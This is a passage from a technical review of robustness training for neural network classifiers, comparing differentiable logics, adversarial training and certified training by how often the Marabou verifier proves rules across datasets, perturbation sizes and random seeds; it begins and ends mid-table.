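| DL2 | 90.0 | 34.1 | 3.2 | 95.9 | 65.0 | 13.5 |
| Gödel | 85.8 | 24.5 | 2.9 | 95.0 | 55.3 | 12.4 |
| Łukasiewicz | 92.2 | 27.0 | 5.9 | 97.4 | 55.3 | 12.4 |
| Product | 92.2 | 30.9 | 3.4 | 96.8 | 57.6 | 12.9 |
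| Yager | 91.2 | 34.3 | 3.4 | 97.9 | 65.6 | 11.8 |
| STL | 41.8 | 44.7 | 10.6 | 97.1 | 97.4 | 73.5 |
| QLL | 51.5 | 49.7 | 14.7 | 95.6 | 95.3 | 69.7 |

On the stricter rule, DL2 and all four fuzzy logics had lower proof rates than the baseline. The differences are at most about two images per network, so they aren't good evidence that the training did harm. They do show that networks can survive 85% to 92% of the experiment's own attacks without any improvement in proof rate. QLL and STL did better than the baseline, but only by about six and three images respectively.

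On *not both*, the networks trained with Gödel and Łukasiewicz logic have the same accuracy, proof rate, undecided share and spread between runs as the baseline, so the constraint loss probably never changed their weights. Yet they withstood 95.0% and 97.4% of their own attacks, which would usually be taken as evidence that the training had worked.

STL and QLL made a large difference on the *not both* rule. Most of that advantage disappeared under *exactly one*, which also requires at least one face from each pair, and QLL's proof rate fell from 69.7% to 14.7%. If a perturbation makes the network overlook a visible face, the output violates *exactly one* but can still satisfy *not both*.

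Flinkow and colleagues state that QLL did better than every other logic in all their experiments. The proofs don't fully support this. In the table above, STL tied with QLL on both threshold rules and was slightly ahead on *not both*. With the best setting for each logic, QLL scored 82.9% on *not both* and STL scored 82.4%, a difference of less than half an image. QLL clearly beat STL only on classification robustness and the clothing rule.

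They also take the results as confirmation that training benefits from a shadow-lifting "and", in which improving any one condition improves the whole. But product logic has this property and did no better than Gödel logic on MNIST, where neither produced any proofs. DL2 has it too, yet its proof rate on *exactly one* was lower than that of Łukasiewicz logic, which lacks it. Most of the results fit better with the explanation that training benefits from a loss that stays informative after the rule holds. STL has such a loss but produced no proofs for classification robustness, so this property isn't enough either.

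### What separates an attack score from a proof

A network's score under its own attack can exceed its proof rate for three reasons. The attack may use a loss that gives poor search directions, it may miss violations even with a better loss, or the verifier may run out of time on images that are safe.

The 2026 design allows a rough estimate of each. Changing only the attack's loss shows how much of the score depended on the old loss. An image can be safe only if the verifier proved it or left it undecided, so the sum of those two shares is an upper limit on true satisfaction. If the share of images that survived the common attack is above that limit, the attack missed violations on at least the difference. For QLL on *exactly one*, for example, Marabou proved 14.7% and left 5.9% undecided, so at most 20.6% of the images are safe. The common attack failed on 49.7%, so it missed violations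 on at least 29.1%.

| Rule and training | Drop after changing the attack's loss (points) | Violations the common attack missed, at least (points) | Undecided (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification robustness, MNIST, Gödel | 94.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Classification robustness, MNIST, DL2 | 47.3 | 0 | 26.4 |
| Classification robustness, MNIST, QLL | 0 | 0 | 30.0 |
| Clothing rule, DL2 | 38.0 | 0 | 36.6 |
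| Exactly one, DL2 | 55.9 | 24.4 | 6.5 |
| Exactly one, QLL | 1.8 | 29.1 | 5.9 |

For the Gödel-trained networks on MNIST, the attack's loss explains almost the whole gap. For the QLL networks on the same rule, timeouts could explain the whole gap, because the share of undecided images is larger than the 21.8 points between the common attack and the proofs. A faster verifier or a longer time limit might raise their proof rate without retraining. Even where the middle column shows zero, the common attack may have missed violations among the undecided images.

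On the dice, timeouts explain little. Even the common attack missed violations on at least about a quarter of the images in both rows, so it was still a weak test. The rule can fail in six ways, because the network can report both faces or neither for each of three pairs. A search with 30 steps and three restarts may move toward one kind of violation and miss another elsewhere in the ball. Running a separate attack for each kind would test this explanation.

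The common attack used QLL's own training loss, which might seem to favour QLL because only its networks had been trained against that loss. Marabou doesn't use any logic's loss to decide whether a rule holds, so its proofs are a useful check. They confirm QLL's lead over DL2 on every rule, but not the claim by Flinkow and colleagues that the gap between attack and proof is consistently smaller with QLL. On *exactly one*, the gap between the networks' own attacks and the proofs was 36.8 points for QLL and 31.2 for STL.

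The 2025 experiment only partly separates the causes. Timeouts, counted separately from counterexamples, made up 28.8% of images for DL2 and 41.4% for fuzzy logic. The attack missed violations on more than half of the images. But every attack on a trained network used a loss that goes flat when the threshold holds, so we can't tell how many violations a better loss would have found. Repeating the attack on the same networks and images with 3 − z as the loss, without the cut-off at zero, would show this.

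## Comparison with adversarial and certified training

Logical constraints aren't needed just to keep a classifier's labels fixed under perturbation. Adversarial training reduces the loss at the worst perturbation an attack can find, and certified training reduces a computed upper bound on the worst-case loss. Logical constraints are worth using only if they improve on these methods or express rules that these methods can't.

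### Constraint loss against adversarial training

Casadio and colleagues compared constraint losses with adversarial training and with data augmentation. For augmentation, they added two altered copies of each image to the training set, chosen within a budget of 0.1 either at random or with the fast gradient sign method. They then attacked all the networks with PGD at increasing budgets, looking for violations of standard robustness and of strong classification robustness.

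Adversarial training gave the best defence against both attacks. The Lipschitz constraint came next, and the constraint for standard robustness helped less. Data augmentation made the small networks less robust than ordinary training did. In a repeat with an 18-layer network, data augmentation did better than ordinary training but worse than adversarial training and the constraint losses.

Surprisingly, adversarial training, which uses only labels, protected standard robustness better than a loss written to enforce it. Part of the reason may be that adversarial training made the network's raw scores smaller. The standard robustness rule allowed these scores to change by up to 10, and a network with smaller scores meets that limit more easily. The constraint loss also had a weight of 0.2 alongside the ordinary loss, while adversarial training replaced the ordinary loss.

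The accuracies on clean images reflect that difference:

| Training | Fashion-MNIST (%) | Traffic signs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.2 | 92.4 |
| Augmentation, random | 88.6 | 92.8 |
| Augmentation, fast gradient sign | 88.8 | 94.5 |
| Adversarial | 85.1 | 83.5 |
| Constraint: standard robustness | 88.2 | 93.3 |
| Constraint: strong classification robustness | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Constraint: Lipschitz | 86.6 | 93.1 |

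On traffic signs, the Lipschitz network was 9.6 points more accurate than the adversarially trained one and nearly as robust, so some users would prefer it. A fair test would vary the weight of each loss and compare the networks at equal accuracy. The study did not verify the adversarially trained networks, so it compares the methods only under attack.

The later comparisons of logics by Flinkow and colleagues have no adversarially trained control. However, their 2026 experiment changes only the loss, keeping the architecture and training settings the same, and one of its losses is nearly the same as the adversarial loss. That loss, QLL's version of classification robustness, produced the networks that were most robust under that rule, which requires only that the label stay stable.

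### Why networks that resist attacks can be hard to certify

For any image, the worst-case loss lies between two numbers that one can compute:

loss at the point an attack finds ≤ worst-case loss in the ball ≤ loss computed from a verifier's bounds

Adversarial training lowers the error rate measured under attack, but it includes nothing to lower the verified error rate, which depends on how tightly a verifier can bound the network's outputs.

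Accuracy under attack can be far higher than certified accuracy. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, trained a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with PGD at a budget of 2/255. The network classified 73.26% of test images correctly under AutoAttack, but a verifier given up to 600 seconds per image certified only six of the first 500 (1.2%). At 8/255 the figures were 41.62% and zero.

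*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), a benchmark of certified training methods, reports certified accuracies of about zero for all its adversarially trained networks. This estimate is based on ten images per network, none of which the verifier certified within 1,000 seconds. Ten failures in a row would be unsurprising even if the true certified accuracy were 10% or 20%, so De Palma's 500 images are better evidence.

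These networks differ from those Flinkow and colleagues trained with Gödel logic, where the verifier found a counterexample for nearly every image. AutoAttack is a strong test, so many of De Palma's uncertified images are probably robust, but the verifier can't prove it in time.

Much of the difficulty of verification comes from unstable neurons, which are ReLUs that switch between on and off somewhere in the perturbation ball and so multiply the cases to check. Mao and colleagues estimated their number by sampling 50 perturbations of each image and counting the ReLUs that switched. Adversarial training left a much smaller share of neurons unstable than ordinary training did, and certified training reduced the share further. On MNIST with a perturbation radius of 0.1, the simplest certified method left about a third as many unstable neurons as EDAC, a strong form of adversarial training.

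### Interval bound propagation with numbers

That simplest method is interval bound propagation (IBP). It brings a verifier's interval bounds into the training loop and trains on the worst output that they allow. If the inputs to a layer have centres c and may move by up to r, the weighted sums have

new centre = Wc + b, new radius = |W|r

where W holds the weights, b holds the constants added to each sum, and |W| is W with its minus signs removed. ReLU then acts on the two ends of each range separately.

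Suppose an input has two pixels with clean values x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, and the perturbation budget is 0.1. A two-unit layer feeds a score that measures the true class's lead over the only other class.

| Quantity | Clean value | Range from intervals |
|---|---|---|
| u₁ = 2x₁ − x₂ | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| u₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.3 |
| ReLU(u₁) | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| ReLU(u₂) | 0.1 | 0 to 0.3 |
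| lead = ReLU(u₁) − 2 · ReLU(u₂) | 0.6 | −0.1 to 1.1 |

The lead never falls below 0.3, but the intervals aren't enough to prove it, because u₁ is lowest only when x₁ = 0.5 and u₂ is highest only when x₁ = 0.7.

With two classes, cross-entropy is ln(1 + exp(−lead)), which is 0.44 on the clean image. Adversarial training would minimise the loss at the true worst point, which is 0.55 and which PGD finds easily here. IBP instead minimises the loss of 0.74 computed from the interval bound of −0.1 on the lead.

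Gradient descent can lower the IBP loss in more than one way. Changing the weight on the second unit from −2 to −1 raises the bound to 0.2, which proves robustness in the ball. Changing the constant in u₂ from −0.9 to −1.2 instead keeps that unit off throughout the ball. This raises the bound to 0.5 and makes it exact, because only one unit still varies. But the second unit may be what identifies images of the rival class, and the network loses accuracy if training also turns the unit off for those images.

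A network trained this way with the full budget from the start may learn very little, because the ranges grow with each layer and drown out the training signal. Practitioners therefore raise the budget gradually from zero and choose initial weights that keep the ranges from growing too fast.

Training with tighter bounds often doesn't produce better networks. In CTBENCH, CROWN-IBP, which uses linear relaxation to tighten the final bound, certified 57.11% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255, compared with 55.99% for IBP, but at 8/255 it certified 32.59%, compared with 35.28% for IBP. The usual explanation is that tighter bounds jump or change steeply when the weights move slightly, which makes them hard to minimise.

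### Methods that mix attacks with bounds

Most newer methods aim for a loss between the attack's lower bound and IBP's upper bound.

*SABR* uses PGD to find a high-loss point and then computes intervals over a small box around it, instead of over the whole perturbation ball. With a box 0.4 times the size of the ball, the example's loss is about 0.63.

TAPS splits the network in two, computes intervals through the first part, and runs PGD on the second part within the resulting ranges. The intervals overestimate the worst case and the attack underestimates it, so the errors partly cancel. The STAPS variant starts from SABR's small box.

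*MTL-IBP* takes a weighted average of the two losses:

(1 − α) · loss at the attacked point + α · loss from interval bounds

With α = 0.5, the example gives 0.65. Setting α to 0 gives adversarial training, and setting it to 1 gives IBP.

None of these mixed losses is a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low training loss does not prove that the network is robust. A complete verifier does that after training, and the mixed loss only has to produce a network on which the verifier succeeds.

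CTBENCH shows the effect on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with the same seven-layer architecture throughout:

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 88.67 | 72.41 | about 0 |
| IBP | 67.49 | 56.10 | 55.99 |
| TAPS | 74.44 | 62.62 | 61.27 |
| SABR | 77.86 | 65.56 | 63.61 |
| STAPS | 77.05 | 66.09 | 64.21 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 67.69 | 64.41 |

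For the IBP network, accuracy under attack and verified accuracy are within 0.11 points of each other, so its true robust accuracy is known almost exactly. MTL-IBP has a gap of 3.28 points but scores higher than IBP on clean accuracy, accuracy under attack and verified accuracy. PGD training still gives the best clean accuracy and accuracy under attack.

Two methods from 2026 aim to recover some of that lost accuracy by learning from an adversarially trained network, the teacher. De Palma's method, CC-Dist, trains the new network to imitate the teacher's internal features. AD-CERT, from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026), uses the teacher's output probabilities instead. It keeps the interval term of MTL-IBP but changes the attack term, so that the network's output on an attacked image is trained to match the teacher's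 output on the clean image. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the verifier certified 65.08% of images for the network trained with AD-CERT, but none of the ten images tried for its teacher.

### The best current figures

The table gives leading results at the usual perturbation budgets. The accuracies under attack are the best that Mao and colleagues obtained with adversarial training, again with seven-layer networks.

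| Dataset and budget | Best under AutoAttack (%) | Certified (%) | Clean accuracy of the certified network (%) | Certified method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.97 | 98.53 | 99.25 | AD-CERT |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.02 | 94.00 | 98.52 | IBP, retuned |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 72.42 | 65.08 | 79.21 | AD-CERT |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 42.48 | 40.39 | 54.84 | SortNet |

One network in the 2026 verification competition did slightly better at 2/255, with 66.04% certified.

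Much larger networks do far better under attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores robust classifiers with AutoAttack, lists 98 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, according to *VanillaBench* (2026). *Auto-ART* reports that a model by Wang and colleagues scores 70.69%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks that model fifth and one by Bartoldson and colleagues first. The best accuracy under attack at 8/255 is therefore at least 30 points above the best certified accuracy in the table. On MNIST, the corresponding gaps are about a point or less.

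SortNet's architecture ensures that its output never changes by more than its input does, so it satisfies Lipschitz robustness with L = 1 for every image, however it is trained. The study by Casadio and colleagues used a looser limit, L = 10, but Marabou didn't prove Lipschitz robustness for any image on any network, including those trained for it. The best certified accuracy among ReLU networks at 8/255 is 35.84%, from AD-CERT.

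The MNIST result at 0.3 comes from Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. They gave each method 300 trials of automatic tuning and plotted the full range of trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy. Plain IBP, the oldest method in the comparison, matched its successors on MNIST and was competitive on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large perturbation budgets has stalled, and that much of the reported progress reflects poor tuning of the older methods.

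They also criticise the common practice of tuning on the test set, which they followed for comparability. When they tuned on separate validation images instead, the results on CIFAR-10 were almost always worse. Each certificate is still valid for its image, but the percentages overstate how well the networks would do on new images.

Trade-off curves like theirs could also change the rankings of the logics, which studies typically compare at one loss weight each.

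### Why the constraint studies need a separate scale

Putting the proof rates for differentiable logics in the same table as certified accuracies would be misleading. Work on certified training uses much larger networks, faster verifiers and usually the whole test set. Many of the logical rules also don't require a correct label, so a proof rate of 99.0% for a threshold on one logit isn't better than a certified accuracy of 94.0%.

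The closest comparison is on classification robustness for MNIST. For the QLL networks at a budget of 0.2, Marabou proved the rule for 46.0% of images. The retuned IBP network has a certified accuracy of 94.0% at 0.3, and a proof at 0.3 also holds at 0.2. An attack broke the QLL networks on about 32% of images, so even if all the others were safe, these networks would still be about 26 points behind. Slow verification therefore can't explain all of the difference.

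But the interval loss may not account for the whole difference, because the QLL networks were much smaller, and Mądry and colleagues found that small networks perform badly under adversarial training. Training the same small network with IBP and verifying it with the same tool would show how much the loss matters.

### Interval bounds on a logical loss

One could train with a logical loss using interval bounds instead of an attack. Capucci and colleagues call a logic sound if a low loss guarantees that the model satisfies the rule. A bound on the loss could provide that guarantee over a whole ball, which an attack can't do.

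For the clothing rule, suppose interval analysis gives a coat image a coat logit of at least 3 throughout the ball, and sandal, sneaker and ankle boot logits of at most 2, 3.5 and 1. The largest possible violations are −1, 0.5 and −2, which DL2 turns into a loss of 0 + 0.5 + 0 = 0.5. No point in the ball has a larger DL2 loss, because a smaller violation never increases its term. If training brings the sneaker's upper bound below 3, the loss becomes 0 and the rule is proved for that image.

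With QLL at p = 1, the same violations give about 0.77. A bound of 0 or less would again be a proof, since QLL's "and" is never below the largest violation. The STL "and" wouldn't allow this simple substitution, because improving one condition can make its combined score worse.

Rules with "or" need more care in QLL because a failed rule can get a passing score. If two alternatives each fail by 0.1, the score should be above zero, but QLL at p = 5 gives 0.1 − (ln 2)/5, or about −0.04. DL2 correctly gives a positive score, 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

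In 2025, Flinkow and colleagues proposed adding certified training to their framework. Their 2026 experiments still used attacks to search for violations, and published results for interval bounds on a differentiable logic are hard to find. IBP reduces accuracy on CIFAR-10, which suggests that combining it with a differentiable logic would also lower accuracy.

In 2020, Lin and colleagues introduced an earlier method with a similar aim, abstraction-refinement training (ART). It trains neural networks on a correctness loss for rules about whole regions of inputs. "Abstraction" means bounding the network's possible outputs over a region, and "refinement" means tightening that bound where it is too loose. If the correctness loss reaches zero, the network provably satisfies the rules. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021) object in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*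 that the loss never reached zero in ART's experiments.

### Classifiers that can't leave training with a violation

Chen and colleagues put the verifier inside the training loop. They built classifiers for three security tasks: detecting spam accounts on Twitter, spam links on Twitter, and websites that secretly mine cryptocurrency on visitors' computers.

Their rules are global, which means that they hold for every possible input and not only near the test data. This matters in security, where attackers can choose inputs unlike anything in the test set. Label stability can't hold globally in its plain form, because any classifier that uses two labels has inputs on the boundary between them. The rules therefore have other forms:

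- *Monotonicity*: raising a chosen feature never makes an input look less malicious.
- *Stability*: changing a chosen feature by any amount moves the score by at most a fixed constant.
- *High confidence*: if the classifier is, say, 98% sure that an input is malicious, changing features that are cheap to fake can't make it look benign.

The classifier is a sum of simple rules, not a neural network. In the mining example, one rule subtracts 1.99 from the score if a website runs at most one background process and doesn't use WebAssembly, a format for fast code in browsers. The classifier labels a website malicious if its total score is 0 or more.

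In each round of training, a verifier searches for a violation of the global rules. For example, it might find that a site with three background processes gets a lower score than the same site with one, which breaks monotonicity. The program turns this counterexample into a constraint on the classifier's weights, trains for one pass while enforcing the constraint, and calls the verifier again. Training stops only when the verifier proves that the classifier satisfies the rules.

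Chen and colleagues enforced five global rules at once on a classifier that detects spam accounts. Compared with XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees, the share of spam accounts detected was 5.4% lower, and the share of genuine accounts wrongly flagged was 0.1% higher. These losses are modest for guarantees that cover every input. However, the method relies on a classifier simple enough to verify repeatedly, and a single check of an image network can take many minutes.

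Another approach is to build the rule into the network's last layer so that no output can break it. This is easy for the dice rule: the network produces one score for each pair of opposite faces, and reports one face if the score is positive and the other if it isn't. The output then contains exactly one face from each pair for every possible photograph. With QLL training, this rule was proved for only 14.7% of images. The redesigned network could still report the wrong faces, and a small perturbation could still change them, so it would need adversarial or certified training as well.

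### Rules that don't come with a label

The case for logical constraints over adversarial training is strongest when more than one answer is acceptable. ACAS Xu, a family of neural networks that help aircraft avoid collisions, chooses between "clear of conflict" and four kinds of turn. If another aircraft is dangerously close, the rule excludes only "clear of conflict", so any of the four turns is acceptable. Adversarial training with cross-entropy needs a target, so an engineer would have to pick one turn and penalise the other three, even though the rule allows them.

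Another ACAS Xu rule applies when the other aircraft is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, while one's own aircraft is flying at 1,145 feet per second or more. In that case, "clear of conflict" must not have the highest score, which marks the worst advice in this system. The rule covers a region of sensor readings rather than a ball around a recorded example, and its requirement on the scores consists of four comparisons joined by "or".

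A logic translates such a rule into a loss automatically, but that loss may be hard to train on. If the score for "clear of conflict" exceeds the other four by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, DL2 multiplies these violations, so the loss is only 0.003. The gradient is also small, so the choice of logic still matters.

Flinkow and colleagues tested rules of this kind on their gliding drone because the ACAS Xu training data isn't public. Besides the Lipschitz rule, they trained separate networks for three rules about where the drone should place its centre of mass. Each percentage is the share of test inputs on which an attack found no violation.

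| Situation | Required output | Ordinary training (%) | DL2 (%) | Fuzzy logics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far above the planned path | at least 0.187 | 34.38 | 98.44 | 98.44 |
| Near the path, at a suitable angle | 0.184 to 0.19 | 0.00 | 95.31 | 82.81 to 85.94 |
| Just above the path, fast and pitching down quickly | at most 0.187 | 0.00 | 95.31 | 92.19 |

All the scores are multiples of 1/64, so the test probably used only 64 inputs, but the gains are large. The typical error rose from 3% of the output range to between 5% and 10%, depending on the rule and the logic. The ordinary network broke the third rule every time, even on random samples, which suggests that the training data alone didn't teach the required behaviour.

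These results come from attacks, not proofs. The rules are also simple enough to turn into penalties by hand. For the first rule, the penalty is how far the output falls below 0.187. A logic saves more work when a specification has many conditions, exceptions and alternatives that an engineer needs to change without designing a new loss each time.

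## Why results differ across datasets, perturbation sizes and seeds

The same network can score very high or very low depending on the test. In a 2024 study, Flinkow and colleagues trained an MNIST network with DL2 to keep the true-class logit above a threshold. Marabou proved the rule for 99% of images at one perturbation budget and for 15% at another. Changing the dataset, random seed or training settings can shift such scores just as much.

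### Perturbation size

A rule that holds throughout a large ball around an image also holds throughout every smaller one, so true satisfaction cannot rise as ε grows. Flinkow and colleagues trained at ε = 0.4 and then ran Marabou on 500 images at five values of ε. Each cell gives the number of images for which Marabou proved the rule, the number for which it found a counterexample, and the number still undecided after 30 seconds.

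| Budget | Baseline | DL2 | Fuzzy logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 195 / 196 / 109 | 495 / 1 / 4 | 498 / 1 / 1 |
| 0.2 | 3 / 441 / 56 | 384 / 29 / 87 | 368 / 29 / 103 |
| 0.3 | 0 / 500 / 0 | 183 / 148 / 169 | 157 / 144 / 199 |
| 0.35 | 0 / 500 / 0 | 117 / 228 / 155 | 84 / 225 / 191 |
| 0.4 | 0 / 500 / 0 | 73 / 283 / 144 | 27 / 266 / 207 |

The published rates exclude timeouts, and for DL2 they fall from 99.80% to 20.51%. Between the smallest and largest budgets, DL2 lost 422 proofs, 282 to counterexamples and 140 to timeouts, so about two-thirds of the decline in proofs comes from real violations.

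The timeouts increase because a verifier's bounds get looser as the ball grows. The two-pixel network from the explanation of interval bounds shows this. For budgets up to about 0.27, the true class's smallest lead and the interval bound on it are

smallest lead = 0.6 − 3ε

interval bound = 0.6 − 7ε

The label cannot change up to ε = 0.2, but interval bounds can prove this only up to about ε = 0.086. The error in the bound is 4ε, so it grows in proportion to the perturbation size. Splitting into cases can remove this error, but a larger ε also adds cases. There is nothing to split until ε exceeds 0.05, when one of the network's two ReLUs can switch between active and inactive.

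The benefit of constraint training also depends on the perturbation size ε. Across all 500 images, the share with a proof was higher for DL2 than for the baseline by 60 percentage points at ε = 0.1, 76 at 0.2, 37 at 0.3 and 15 at 0.4. The measured gain is largest at intermediate sizes because even an ordinary network satisfies the rule on most images when ε is small enough, and hardly any network does when ε is large enough.

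The gap between two logics can change in the same way. In 2026, Flinkow and colleagues verified each network at the perturbation size used to train it and at half that size.

| Rule and dataset | Training | Proved at half budget (%) | Proved at full budget (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification robustness, MNIST (0.1 and 0.2) | Baseline | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | DL2 | 38.6 | 10.4 |
| | QLL | 88.2 | 46.0 |
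| Logit threshold, MNIST (0.05 and 0.1) | Baseline | 66.6 | 2.0 |
| | DL2 | 95.6 | 24.2 |
| | QLL | 100.0 | 93.4 |
| Clothing rule, Fashion-MNIST (0.05 and 0.1) | Baseline | 54.0 | 19.0 |
| | DL2 | 85.6 | 31.0 |
| | QLL | 99.8 | 87.2 |
| Exactly one, dice (2/255 and 4/255) | Baseline | 27.6 | 6.2 |
| | DL2 | 25.3 | 3.2 |
| | QLL | 42.4 | 14.7 |

For the logit-threshold rule, QLL leads DL2 by 4.4 points at a perturbation size of 0.05 and by 69.2 points at 0.1. Someone who tested only at 0.05 would conclude that the choice of logic hardly matters for this rule.

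For QLL on classification robustness, the proof rate fell by 42.2 points, mostly because of timeouts. The undecided share rose by 29.2 points and the counterexample share by 13.0. With a faster verifier, the decline might therefore be much smaller.

Some perturbation budgets are too large for any classifier to be robust on most images. At ε = 0.5, the ball around every MNIST test image contains the uniformly grey picture. A classifier gives that picture one label, so classification robustness can hold only for images of that class, about a tenth of the dataset. This limit doesn't apply to a logit threshold, because a network can give all ten classes a high logit on the grey picture.

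Classes can start to conflict well before ε reaches 0.5. Two balls overlap if no pixel differs by more than 2ε between their centres. Handwritten digits are nearly black and white, so two different digits usually differ by close to 1 in at least one pixel, and their balls don't overlap even at ε = 0.4. But if a grey coat and a grey pullover differ by at most 0.35 at every pixel, their balls overlap at ε = 0.2, and no classifier can be robust on both.

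### Datasets

The 2026 experiments on classification robustness used the same small architecture, budget and training settings for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. With QLL, Marabou proved the rule for 46.0% of digit images but only 23.2% of clothing images. Part of this gap exists before any perturbation, because a misclassified image can't satisfy the rule. Ordinary networks misclassified 2.4% of digit images and 12.6% of clothing images, a difference of about 10 points. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from correctly classified clothing images that lie close to another class.

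The higher a classifier's constraint security is at the start, the less training can add. In the 2024 study, constraint security could rise by almost 100 points for standard robustness on MNIST, but by only about 36 for the rule about groups of traffic signs.

Input size also matters. The traffic signs that Casadio and colleagues used have 2,304 inputs, compared with 784 for Fashion-MNIST. In the weighted sum from the explanation of adversarial examples, a budget of 0.1 shifted the total by 3.9 with 784 inputs and would shift it by 11.5 with 2,304. This may help explain why Lipschitz training led to far fewer proofs for traffic signs than for Fashion-MNIST at the same budget. It can't be the whole explanation, because a network can learn smaller weights and the traffic sign photographs also vary in lighting and background.

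Even when images are the same size, the perturbation budget that makes a meaningful test depends on the dataset. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained four-layer residual networks to classify MNIST digits and to detect frost in pictures of the surface of Mars. They shrank the Mars pictures to 28 by 28 grey pixels to match MNIST and trained without any constraint. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved that the label was stable for about half of the images at ε = 0.007 on MNIST, but at ε = 0.0008 on Mars. A budget of 0.001 would therefore be easy on MNIST and hard on Mars.

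In certified training, accuracy depends on both the dataset and the perturbation budget. In the benchmark by Mao and colleagues, raising the MNIST budget from 0.1 to 0.3 lowered the certified accuracy of MTL-IBP from 98.37% to 93.90%. On CIFAR-10, raising the budget from 2/255 to 8/255 lowered it from 64.41% to 35.41%, although both budgets are far smaller than those for MNIST. On TinyImageNet, a harder set of small photographs, certified accuracy was only 27.73% at 1/255. Even an ordinarily trained network of the same design classifies only 47.96% of those photographs correctly.

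Each dice photograph has 2,352 inputs, three for each of 784 pixels, but only 272 photographs are available for training. Small datasets make training less repeatable. The accuracy of the five ordinary dice networks had a standard deviation of 4.7 points, compared with 0.4 for the MNIST networks.

### When the ball contains no other valid input

Every point in a ball around an image is an image that a camera could in principle produce, as long as its pixels stay within the legal range. A language classifier, by contrast, first turns a sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and only some lists correspond to sentences. In their 2025 paper on property-driven training, Flinkow and colleagues cite work by Casadio and colleagues showing that a ball around one embedding may contain no other valid sentence.

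A network could be proven robust within a small ball around every test sentence's embedding and still change its answer when someone rewords a sentence. Suppose a sentence has the two-number embedding (0.2, 0.7) and a paraphrase has (0.5, 0.7). A ball with ε = 0.1 around the first embedding misses the paraphrase. A ball with ε = 0.3 reaches it, but also lets the second number range from 0.4 to 1.0, which may take in sentences with other meanings.

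Casadio and colleagues proposed boxes with separate limits for each dimension. A box from 0.2 to 0.5 in the first dimension and from 0.68 to 0.72 in the second covers both sentences and little else. Flinkow and colleagues built their framework around such boxes. A convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains all the chosen points, would fit more closely but require too much computation. On text, a high proof rate for a small ball may therefore be weaker evidence of robustness than a lower rate for a well-chosen box.

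### Random seeds

The random seed determines a network's starting weights, the order of its training images, and the points where attacks start. Two runs that differ only in their seed can have very different proof rates.

For classification robustness on MNIST at ε = 0.2, DL2's proof rate over five seeds was 10.4% with a standard deviation of 21.6 points. Rates can't be negative, so the five runs can't be spread evenly around that average. Rates of 49%, 3%, 0%, 0% and 0% would fit:

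mean = (49 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 10.4

standard deviation = √[ (38.6² + 7.4² + 3 · 10.4²) / 4 ] = 21.6

These five numbers are an illustration, because the paper gives only the mean and standard deviation, but few other sets would match both. If each run covered 100 images, every rate is a whole percentage, and the only sets that fit have one run at 49% and the other four adding up to 3%. Four of the five DL2 networks therefore had almost no proofs, while the fifth had a rate slightly above the QLL average of 46.0%.

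DL2's flat loss may be the reason, because early luck in finding violations could decide how a run ends. Nobody has tested this.

The proof rate of the QLL runs also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 23.2 points, but apparently for a different reason. Their resistance to attack was steady, at 67.8% with a standard deviation of 4.0, while the share of images Marabou left undecided varied most, with a standard deviation of 28.8. At half the perturbation budget, where Marabou finished nearly every image, the standard deviation of the proof rate was only 2.7. So the seeds seem to have affected how quickly Marabou could analyse the QLL networks more than how robust they were.

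Le and Cao found an even wider spread among ordinary networks. They trained ten networks per dataset, stopped each one at the same accuracy, and tried to verify the first 100 test images, allowing up to five minutes per image. On MNIST at ε = 0.007, the proof rate averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points, although accuracy varied by only 0.057 points.

Much of this is because the proof rate falls steeply as the budget grows. The average fell from 81.6% at ε = 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, or about 30 points for each 0.001. If one network can tolerate perturbations 0.001 larger than another on every image, a difference of only 14%, its proof rate at 0.007 will be about 30 points higher. Modest differences in tolerance therefore produce large differences in proof rate when networks are tested at a budget where the average is near half.

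Le and Cao also surveyed 11 papers on certified robustness. The largest improvement in each ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 points, and none of the papers gave confidence intervals. They conclude that the improvements are probably unconvincing because they are smaller than the spread between seeds. They are right to ask for confidence intervals, but their comparison is weak because they measured that spread on networks without robustness training. Mao and colleagues repeated six certified training methods with three seeds on five combinations of dataset and perturbation size, and the standard deviation of certified accuracy was never above 0.68 points.

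Even small variation between seeds can affect a ranking. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MTL-IBP is 0.20 points ahead of STAPS in the benchmark's main table. Over three seeds, however, MTL-IBP averages 64.00% (standard deviation 0.37) and STAPS averages 63.96% (standard deviation 0.27), so the two methods are effectively tied.

Adversarial training seems about as repeatable when researchers measure robustness by attack. In *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* (2021), four runs of a PGD-based method on CIFAR-10 averaged 43.1% accuracy under a max-norm attack at ε = 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.61 points. The attack's seed matters less. *RobustBench* (2020) reports that AutoAttack gave almost the same robust accuracy across four seeds on each of four networks.

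| Training | Dataset and budget | Measure | Seeds | Mean ± standard deviation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
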